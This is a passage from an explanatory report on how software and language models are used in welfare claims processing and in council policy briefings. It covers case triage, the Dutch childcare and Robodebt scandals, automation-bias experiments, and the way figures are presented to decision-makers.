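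Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into steps. In their method, SPEC, a model first retrieves the relevant guidance and turns it into a checklist of requirements. A second step compares each requirement with the stated facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. A third step reviews those markings and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. If one could, the system names the missing fact and makes no determination. With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the checking and reviewing steps, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%, so much of SPEC's accuracy on those cases seems to depend on the separate review.

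These are constructed cases with facts cleanly removed, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. The researchers did not test whether adjudicators make better decisions with SPEC's output. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may hold back more often. Still, the list of missing facts is more useful for sorting than a confidence figure, because it shows the caseworker what to ask the claimant.

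In some services, most cases may not be routine. The study also cites separate research in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of unemployment claims. An office with claims like those could not send 80% of them to quick confirmation, however high its system's confidence.

### Fixed triggers and quick grants

An office can also use fixed legal triggers to refer cases for full review, whatever the system's confidence. It might require a review whenever a decision would end a family's housing support, the claimant and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, or the claimant asks. Lawyers can check the list of triggers against the statute, and claimants can point to it if the office ignores it. The list also stays the same when a supplier updates its model, whereas a confidence of 95% may mean something different afterwards.

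Triggers can miss exceptions that nobody thought of in advance. Broad triggers catch more of these, but they also send more claims to review. If a trigger for any health condition applied to 4,000 of the 10,000 claims, the reviews would take 1,333 hours, twice what the office has.

A third approach sorts cases by whether the proposal is to grant or refuse. The office confirms proposed grants quickly but refuses nobody without a full review. This makes sense when a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong payment, and it protects claimants with unusual circumstances, even ones nobody foresaw. If 2,500 of the 10,000 proposals were refusals, the reviews would take 833 hours.

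The British process for Universal Credit advances comes fairly close to separating routine cases from exceptional ones, because it sends only flagged requests to an employee. The Department for Work and Pensions told MPs in December 2025 that employees had rejected about 7,000 of the requests its model marked as high-risk. Those rejections directly saved less than £5 million over three years, although the department said its wider controls had prevented far more fraud.

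Sorting cases by whether the proposal grants or refuses a claim can miss some harm to claimants. An award that is too low looks like a grant but is partly a refusal, so the office should compare the proposal with what the claimant asked for. A claimant who wrongly receives an award may also have to repay it later. Offices therefore need to treat reductions, sanctions and demands for repayment as adverse decisions that require full review.

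These methods work best together. An office could apply its legal triggers first, then refer all remaining adverse proposals, and then use confidence only to sort the remaining proposals to grant. It should also fully review a random sample of the cases handled quickly to estimate their error rate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance and checked entitlement afterwards, so parents could later owe large sums. A parliamentary committee found that, from 2012 onwards, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs (NL Times, 2020). These parents lost the allowance without being told why and had to repay what they had already received.

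Software helped select the parents for investigation. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy and used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An employee reviewed high-scoring applications but was not told why they scored high, which made it hard to tell a suspicious file from an unusual one. Officials selected other victims without the model, investigating whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency under suspicion.

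The ruinous debts came from how officials and judges applied the law. Suppose a family received €10,000 in allowances and should have paid €1,500 itself, but could prove payments of only €1,300. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, the family could owe the full €10,000 instead of an amount in proportion to the missing €200. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved this approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The court did not adopt an interpretation that took proportionality into account until 2019 (Verfassungsblog, 2021).

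Managers made this worse by building a process that treated mistakes as fraud and dual nationality as suspicious, and that gave parents no reasons they could contest. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the lower house of parliament (the Tweede Kamer), concludes first that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery.

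A fairer model would have spared some parents from discriminatory selection, but any parent it selected could still have lost everything over a small mistake. A hardship rule would have prevented many of the worst debts even with the biased model, although foreign parents would still have faced more checks. Referring a case to an official does little good if the official thinks the law allows only one answer.

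The compensation scheme may also have involved too little individual judgement, this time in paying money out rather than recovering it. The government compensated 44,000 people, far more than the several thousand it had expected. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims and had each received €30,000 or more despite internal warnings.

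### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software. It compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no earnings while on benefits. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so A$13,000 of income appears unreported. People with irregular work were the most exposed to this error, and many people need benefits because their work is irregular.

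The government had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but officials investigated a discrepancy before raising a debt and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work. Recipients got a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures, and if they did not respond or could not find old payslips, the system could use their average income instead. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year.

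In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software matched records, calculated average incomes and issued letters on a huge scale. Managers and ministers chose to use an average as proof of debt, to remove the checks and to make recipients disprove the result. The law did not require any of this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, which called for actual fortnightly income. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that it was "neither fair nor legal". The scheme had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

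A confidence threshold would probably not have helped, because dividing by 26 involves no uncertainty that the software could report. A simple legal trigger would have worked much better. If the office had referred every case without fortnightly earnings records to an official with the time and power to get payslips, it would have issued few of these debts.

Michigan's automated unemployment system also decided cases on inadequate evidence. Afane and colleagues report that it falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and that many had wages or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered.

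### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

A referral protects the claimant in the example of the 10,000 claims, but it can be a burden in a fraud and error programme. Britain's Targeted Case Reviews check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are getting the right amount, and claimants may have to send documents and answer questions about their finances. The programme has grown quickly since 2022. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They expect the programme to reach millions of people in the coming years.

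Ministers' answers in Parliament show how the selection process has changed. In April 2024, a minister said that DWP used "advanced analytics" to find patterns suggesting fraud or error, so that teams including the Targeted Case Review agents could examine the claims (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2024). That December, another minister said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select claims for these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). Both answers can be true, because software can match records against fixed criteria without calculating a score. The charity Child Poverty Action Group describes this kind of automated data matching in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*.

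A minister said on 22 October 2026 that DWP did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Less than a month later, IBTimes UK reported on the department's test of an AI model for choosing which claims to review. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a review is not a fraud investigation, though it may lead to one. But an MP who asked only about direct referrals would not have learned about the test.

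Better selection could benefit claimants by reducing the number of correct claims that are reviewed. CPAG cites a DWP estimate that about 30% of reviewed claims would turn out to be incorrect, so about 700 of every 1,000 people reviewed would have a correct claim. If a model raised the rate to 45%, that number would fall to 550. To test this, DWP would need to compare the model's choices with a random sample and with the existing method. It would also need to check whether some groups face more reviews that find nothing wrong.

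DWP's promise that staff will make all the decisions covers the award but not the effects of the review itself. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. During a review that began in 2024, her doctor warned DWP that she was a suicide risk. The department still opened further reviews, including one in November 2026 that it started without waiting the six months it is supposed to leave after the previous one. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints about DWP, found that the department had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team.

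Nothing indicates that the model under test selected her, but her case shows why the cost of a review, *R* in the formula above, should include harm to the claimant as well as staff time. DWP already had the doctor's warning and the date of the previous review, and these should have stopped the November review. It could have used a fixed rule to check them before anyone opened the review, however likely the claim was to contain an error.

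## Showing a proposal and its figures to a caseworker

In the hypothetical claim described earlier, the software classified a one-off back payment as ordinary wages and proposed refusing the claim. Whether the caseworker notices the mistake depends partly on what appears beside the proposal and how long that information takes to check.

### What to put on the screen

A caseworker who sees a specific proposal, such as "refuse, because monthly earnings exceed the limit", knows which fact to check first. They also see an answer before forming their own, which can cause serious harm when that answer is wrong.

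In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. A control group worked alone, while the rest saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Caseworkers averaged 49% correct alone and 76% with the best chatbots, which were 96% to 100% accurate. But on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. The relative drop from wrong suggestions was largest on easy questions, at about two-thirds, though there were only four of these. Caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

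These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims, so officials with more training in one programme might do better. But experience doesn't seem to be enough to catch wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions also won't disappear soon. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI helps people with SNAP, the best model scored 77% in October 2026.

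Each fact behind the proposal should link to its place in the file. A link from the earnings figure to the right line of the payslip would show the caseworker the back payment in seconds, whereas a link to the whole file would leave them searching. People seem much more likely to check evidence when it is nearby. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered factual questions with help from a language model. When its answers included links to websites, participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict in a fact-checking task, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. However, they had only eight claims to check and up to five minutes for each, more time than a caseworker with 120 proposals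 a day has.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. In the experiment with website links, adding sources to a bare answer raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale even when the answer was wrong. And links lead only to what the software used, so if the summary leaves out the partner's departure, it has no link to that information.

A list of missing or conflicting facts helps with such omissions. For this claim it might read "form lists two adults; message says partner has moved out", so the caseworker knows what to ask. A proposal shown without such a list may discourage people from asking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate. "Ask for more evidence"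 should therefore be as easy to choose as "award" or "refuse".

A caseworker may take an empty list to mean that the file is complete. The language models that Afane and colleagues tested on unemployment claims often missed gaps, and some gaps are hard to put on a checklist. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, ran language models on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track progress towards a family's planned goals, but they failed to detect case developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, and practitioners most wanted help with those. A screen that lists the checks the software performed is safer than one that describes the file as complete.

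The caseworker also needs the applicable rule, preferably quoted exactly and with the date of the version, so they can check whether a one-off payment counts as earnings. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that agencies and courts may believe unreliable AI explanations, and recommends tying explanations to verifiable records. Software can do some of this checking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks California's food-benefit decisions against the state's written eligibility rules. But citing the correct rule can make a wrong refusal look well founded. In this claim, the refusal could quote the correct earnings limit but rely on an incorrect earnings figure.

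The last item is a list of alternatives, meaning the other lawful outcomes and the facts that support each. Alternatives matter most where the law gives the caseworker discretion, because a proposal shown alone can make a choice look like a calculation. The list can also mislead if it leaves out a lawful option or includes only weak ones that make the proposal look better.

### Error rates for similar cases

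Even an accurate overall error rate may be of little help to a caseworker judging a particular case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify 60 fictitious tissue samples by their predominant colour, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on all 10 samples of one type and right on the other 50. The researchers told one group that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

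In the second half of the assisted samples, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes on the problem type than those given no figure, and did not differ significantly from those who had read "80% correct". Giving an error rate may therefore help, but there is little evidence here that the negative wording works better. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed did not enable students to recognise when it was failing. Those given no figure later estimated its error rate quite accurately, at 22%, yet they had followed its bad recommendations the most.

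For the claimant with the back payment, the useful figure is the error rate for claims with irregular earnings. An office can calculate it from reviewed cases, but the more narrowly it defines the group, the fewer cases it has. Two errors in seven similar claims would be a reason for care, but seven claims are too few for a reliable estimate of the error rate.

### Why one flag in four can be right

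Confidence figures and risk scores are easy to misread when the predicted event is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 16 of them along with 49 honest ones. The system has found 80% of the fraudulent claims, but only about 25% of the claims it flagged are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
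| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims. Yet just 16 of its 65 flags are right, or about one in four, because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 2%, is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

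*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Here, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is 0.016 / 0.065, or 25%. With the same system, that share would be 64% if 10% of all claims were fraudulent and 7% if 0.5% were. Caseworkers in all three offices would see the same "high risk" label.

A colour band has the same weakness. Red is quick to see and useful for ordering a queue, but the caseworker can't tell from it whether the risk is 25% or 90%. A percentage shows the difference, provided the caseworker knows what it is a percentage of. This system's supplier could truthfully advertise 80%, the share of fraud the system catches, or 95%, the share of all claims it classifies correctly. The 95% figure is especially misleading, since a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of claims correctly.

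A count is harder to misunderstand. "Of the last 65 flagged claims, 16 were fraudulent" makes clear which claims the figure covers and that 49 of the people flagged were honest. It also shows how much evidence there is. Both 16 out of 65 and 4 out of 16 are about a quarter, but the true rate plausibly lies between about 16% and 36% in the first case and between 10% and 49% in the second. The count combines claims that barely crossed the threshold with near-certain ones, so an office with enough past cases should count only those with similar scores. The office also has to establish the outcomes independently, because if caseworkers saw the flags and deferred to them, some of the 16 "frauds" may be honest claimants whom nobody properly checked.

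If the screen shows a probability for each claim, the office must check that these probabilities are calibrated. It can group past claims by predicted risk and compare each group's prediction with what happened. If the 65 flagged claims had an average predicted risk of 80%, the system was badly overconfident. Developers can often correct this by using past cases to convert raw scores into observed frequencies. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) did so in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* before showing confidence figures to participants.

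Even a calibrated figure can be right on average and wrong for a particular group. Suppose a system shows a 25% probability of fraud for every flagged claimant. Among the 40 with regular earnings, 14 committed fraud (35%), and among the 25 with irregular earnings, 2 did (8%). The figure is too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

Caseworkers may not use scores as designers expect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they cited the tool's reliance on historical data and its lack of context. An office that relies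 on these scores should check the calibration of very high and very low scores first.

### Recommendation or evidence only

An office can avoid much of the influence of wrong proposals by not showing caseworkers any proposals. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, never shows employees the score from its Advances model. A less drastic option is to have software organise the facts or suggest questions, and leave the conclusion to the caseworker.

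In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool with Colorado's unemployment insurance office. The tool read a claim, suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions to the claimant or employer. Eight adjudicators worked on historical claims, using the tool in some weeks but not in others, and produced 788 drafts. Quality assurance staff compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

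All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant, and reviewers found no clear improvement in quality. The two adjudicators who said it often helped them find new topics wrote better questions with it, closing a gap with their colleagues, but two people are too few to establish that the tool would make an office more consistent. A stronger model in a busier office might help more, because these adjudicators had no backlog and the researchers had to use a small model that could run inside the department's secure systems.

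Showing recommendations can still improve decisions a great deal when they are usually right. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, the best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the gain would have been larger had caseworkers followed the suggestions more often. On hard questions, they reached only 65% accuracy even when every suggestion was correct. The office could also show proposals selectively. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a method that reduced automation bias by withholding some recommendations. Afane and colleagues' SPEC method does something similar on unemployment claims when a decisive fact is missing.

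### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study became a standard reason to doubt designers' long-held hope that explanations would help people spot bad advice. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions, with about 100 people in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

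Language models write much more fluent explanations, but the pattern looks similar. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Sources without an explanation worked better, raising agreement with correct answers to 73% and cutting agreement with wrong ones to 68%. Participants did somewhat better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. One answer, for example, put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

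People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. Warren and colleagues found that 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Yet explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. They used it 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. Easy access to the evidence may have limited the harm from checking less.

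An explanation seems to help only if it makes the proposal easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. "Refuse, because earnings are too high" saves the caseworker no checking, whereas "March earnings include £900 labelled 'arrears'" points to a line they can read in seconds.

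Showing arguments for more than one outcome might also make people trust the AI less. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the two most likely answers. In a pilot this reduced the harm from wrong advice, but in the main study it made no significant difference to accuracy. When they showed the second argument only in cases where the AI was unsure, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, again without a clear gain in accuracy. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines how agreement among several AI systems can pressure people to conform. For a caseworker, a second option probably helps most when the law leaves a choice between outcomes.

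### Asking for a judgement first

A more forceful approach makes people think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of this. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, click a button to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it.

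When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with one of the three forced designs. The forced designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but participants with no AI got 49%. Over all the questions, people with the forced designs did no better than those who saw the advice immediately, presumably because they also second-guessed some correct suggestions.

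Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst with people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking. Caseworkers who give their own answer first may also move towards the AI's answer once they see it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared participants' independent estimates in a pathology task with those they gave after seeing an AI's figure. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and time pressure appeared to increase the AI's influence.

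Caseworkers who decide before seeing a proposal can also come to trust it because it agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found that street-level officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. If the caseworker and the system both wrongly classify the back payment as wages, deciding first may only make the caseworker surer of the mistake. When the two disagree, though, the office at least has a record of the caseworker's judgement before the proposal could influence it.

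### When friction is worth it

One objection is that caseworkers have no time for this and will resent it. Adding one minute to each of 120 proposals would take two hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forced thinking can worsen automation bias and cites "alert fatigue" among physicians. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline answers.

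Annoyance is a real drawback, but users' preferences are a poor guide to whether a tool works. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. The Colorado adjudicators liked a tool that, on average, improved neither their speed nor their questions.

The time is easier to justify for difficult claims than for routine ones. Suppose 20 of the 120 proposals concern difficult claims and 15% of these proposals are wrong, while the other 100 concern routine claims and 1% are wrong. Suppose also that a one-minute first judgement reduces acceptance of wrong proposals by 16 percentage points, as with the meals. The caseworker would then avoid one error for every 42 minutes spent on first judgements of difficult claims, but would need more than ten hours to avoid one on routine claims.

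Second-guessing makes the difference larger. On routine claims, the extra step would lose its benefit if it led the caseworker to wrongly change or reject one correct proposal in about 600, compared with one in 35 on difficult claims. An office should therefore use these steps mainly on the claims it refers for full review.

The step can also be much smaller than deciding the whole claim. Before showing the proposed refusal, the software could display the last payslip and require the caseworker to enter the claimant's regular monthly wage. Anyone who read the payslip would probably leave out the back payment, and the software could then show the mismatch with its own figure. None of these experiments tested exactly this design, so an office should try it on old claims first, including some with correct proposals.

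## Putting policy options before ministers and councillors

Policy choices rarely have a single right answer, because they depend on values that people dispute, such as how much more a poor household's warmth should count than anyone else's. A council's decision to spend money on heating aid instead of buses can't be proved wrong from a file, as a caseworker's decision can if it rests on a misread payslip.

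Policy decisions are much rarer than case decisions. An office that handles 10,000 claims can check its proposals against the outcomes. A city council might decide on heating aid only once a winter, and it never finds out what the rejected option would have done, so it has too few results to tell whether the predictions in its briefings are calibrated. Politicians also have to defend their choices in public, and a mayor can't satisfy a pensioner who got no aid by explaining that the software ranked another group higher.

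A goal like "help people heat their homes" is too vague for a program to work with until someone turns it into a number, and whoever does that decides part of what the goal is. Politicians therefore cannot simply set the goals and leave software to find the best means.

Politicians have good reasons to want help with their reading. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025) describes part-time councillors who come home from their day jobs to 600 pages of technical reports two days before a crucial meeting. PoliticsHome reported that the UK Parliament has run a pilot in which some MPs use Microsoft Copilot to summarise reports and correspondence. Fortune (2025) reported that the mayor of San Jose, California, uses ChatGPT for work and that the city had bought 89 licences for its workers by July 2025.

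### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose a city has €2 million for heating aid, and an official asks a language model to draft the briefing for the council. The work has five steps: framing the question, generating options, estimating their effects, comparing them and recommending one.

The official might ask, "How should the city distribute €2 million in heating aid this winter?" This wording excludes insulation, which would help fewer homes but for many winters. It also assumes that the city should spend the money. The official may have typed the question quickly, without noticing either choice.

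The model then generates options. A political choice is probably easiest to miss at this stage, because councillors can't vote for an option that nobody showed them. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* makes this point about officials who ask chatbots to summarise a policy area, since the answer always leaves something out. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that the options shown to simulated participants steered what they did, whereas persuasion did not. Those participants were AI agents, so the finding only hints at how councillors behave. A simple precaution is to ask for a long list of options, keep it, and record who dropped each one and why.

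Estimating effects requires assumptions about prices, take-up and how people will respond. If nobody supplies a take-up rate, a model's draft may assume that everyone eligible gets the money. Drafts also tend to omit effects that are hard to measure, such as the embarrassment of applying for aid, and so in effect value them at zero. Models may also miss obstacles that any local official would know about. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared social security recommendations from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with those in ten research papers, and found that the models disregarded conflicts of interest and barriers to implementation. Both models are now old, and ten papers are a small sample, but a newer model still can't take account of a staff shortage at the city's benefits office unless someone provides that information.

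Comparing policy options requires deciding how much each effect counts. Most of these political choices are already built into the figures when the model recommends an option, so deleting the recommendation changes less than it might seem to.

### Two million euros of heating aid

Suppose the city has 5,000 households in fuel poverty, meaning that they can't afford to heat their homes properly, and the briefing offers two options. Option A automatically credits €200 to the energy bill of each of 10,000 households, of which 2,000 are in fuel poverty. Option B pays €500 to each of 4,000 households, of which 3,000 are in fuel poverty, but households have to apply. Each option costs €2 million if every eligible household gets the money.

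| | Do nothing | A | B if everyone applies | B if 60% apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Fuel-poor households paid | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Money to fuel-poor households | €0 | €400,000 | €1,500,000 | €900,000 |
| Fuel-poor households left out | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Money left over | €2,000,000 | €0 | €0 | €800,000 |

A reaches more households overall, but B reaches more fuel-poor households if everyone applies. If only a share *t* of the fuel-poor households apply, B reaches 3,000 × *t* of them, which is fewer than A's 2,000 when *t* is below two thirds.

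The relevant take-up rate is the one among fuel-poor households, which can be lower than the overall rate. If all 1,000 better-off households apply but only 2,000 of the 3,000 fuel-poor households do, overall take-up is 75%, but B reaches no more fuel-poor households than A.

The result also depends on whether the briefing's measure is households reached or euros paid. Each fuel-poor household that receives B gets €500 instead of the €200 under A, so B gives fuel-poor households more money in total unless their take-up falls below about 27%. At 60% take-up, B reaches fewer fuel-poor households than A but gives them more than twice as much money in total.

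Suppose the software combines everything into one score, counting each fuel-poor household as 1 and every other household as *v*. At full take-up, A scores 2,000 + 8,000*v* and B scores 3,000 + 1,000*v*, so A ranks first whenever *v* is above 1/7. B ranks first only if the council values helping a fuel-poor household more than seven times as much as helping another household.

But this score counts a payment of €200 the same as one of €500. If the software counts euros instead, A scores 400,000 + 1,600,000*v* and B scores 1,500,000 + 500,000*v*, so A scores higher only if *v* is above 1. Anyone who gives fuel-poor households any priority would then rank B higher. A councillor who sees only the final score would not know that the ranking depended on whether the software counted payments or euros.

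### What the briefing must show

The briefing should therefore name its measure and show the result on at least one other measure that a reasonable councillor might prefer. It should give a range for any figure that could change the ranking. If take-up in similar schemes has been 55% to 85%, B would reach 1,650 to 2,550 fuel-poor households, a range that includes A's 2,000.

Councillors given only a range have to work out why it matters, so the briefing should also state the assumption that the ranking depends on: "B reaches more fuel-poor households than A only if at least two thirds of them apply." Councillors could then ask whether the city can pay B automatically, or fund a charity to help people apply. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* similarly recommends that health estimates come with an explanation of which uncertainties matter for policymakers'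 decisions and which options hold up despite them.

Some people lose out under either option. Option A leaves out 3,000 fuel-poor households. Option B would leave out 2,000 if everyone eligible applied, but those who don't apply may be the people least able to fill in a form. B also gives nothing to many households just above the poverty line, and a councillor should know before the vote that they may be angry about it.

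The table should include doing nothing because the effects of the other options can only be measured against it. If a national rebate will already lift 1,000 of B's households out of fuel poverty, the city's payment to them achieves less than the table shows. Doing nothing also leaves €2 million for something else, and officials should say in the briefing what that could be.

### How policymakers read figures

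Even a good table may not influence officials much. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) showed 191 US federal officials descriptions of hypothetical programmes. They varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the final outcome or only a step towards it. The officials then chose the highest cost at which they would fund the programme, from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

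They valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in valuation for a 1% change in impact, was 0.33. It would have been 1 if their valuations had risen in proportion to impact.

Some of this may reflect real preferences, since an official can value launching a programme whatever its size. But Toma and Bell tested two ways of making the figures easier to use. The elasticity rose by 0.26 when officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they were shown the annual cost per person helped, which they could have calculated from figures they already had. Difficulty with the arithmetic therefore seems to explain part of the problem. The programmes were hypothetical and only 13% of the invited officials took part, but a side-by-side table takes so little effort that it is worth adopting anyway.

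A single cost figure can mislead, though. Option A costs €1,000 per fuel-poor household paid and B costs €667. At 60% take-up, B spends €1.2 million on 1,800 fuel-poor households, which is still €667 each. B looks better on this measure at any take-up, so readers can't see from it that a different take-up assumption reverses the ranking.

The way an effect is expressed also influences which programmes people recommend. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 people in US local government to choose between hypothetical programmes (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the summary gave it as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In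 the study's fictional city, where 6% of renters faced eviction, a fall of 1.5 percentage points is the same as a fall of 25%, but the second sounds much bigger. An official who has a language model write the summary may also be leaving the choice of format to the model.

The quality of the evidence had little effect on participants' recommendations. Evidence from a randomised experiment made a recommendation only 2.2 percentage points more likely than evidence from focus groups did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the evidence as more reliable when the effect was large. An AI-written briefing that opens with a big effect from a weak study could therefore be very persuasive, and a later line about the study's design may not correct that impression. Only 2.5% of participants were elected officials, and only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed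 responded, so politicians may respond differently to the evidence.

Christensen and Moynihan describe how politicians play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. In a survey experiment, 954 Danish city councillors saw invented figures in which 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with another, though the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. When the schools had neutral names, about three quarters of the councillors identified the better one. Similar questions then labelled the providers as public or private, a contested issue in Danish local politics. Councillors whose views matched the figures were right 84% to 98% of the time, but those whose views conflicted most with the figures were right only 38% to 61% of the time.

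In a third experiment, more evidence did not bring councillors closer together. Some saw one comparison and others saw five, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap between the councillors most in favour of private provision and those most against it was 28 percentage points with one comparison and 50 with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that result was not statistically significant. Adding another annex, the usual response to a disputed briefing, therefore seems unlikely to change many minds, even if a language model can write it in seconds.

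It might help to have councillors agree on the measure before they see which option scores best on it, though none of these experiments tested this. A councillor who has said in public that the aim is to reach fuel-poor households would find it awkward to switch to judging options by total reach an hour later.

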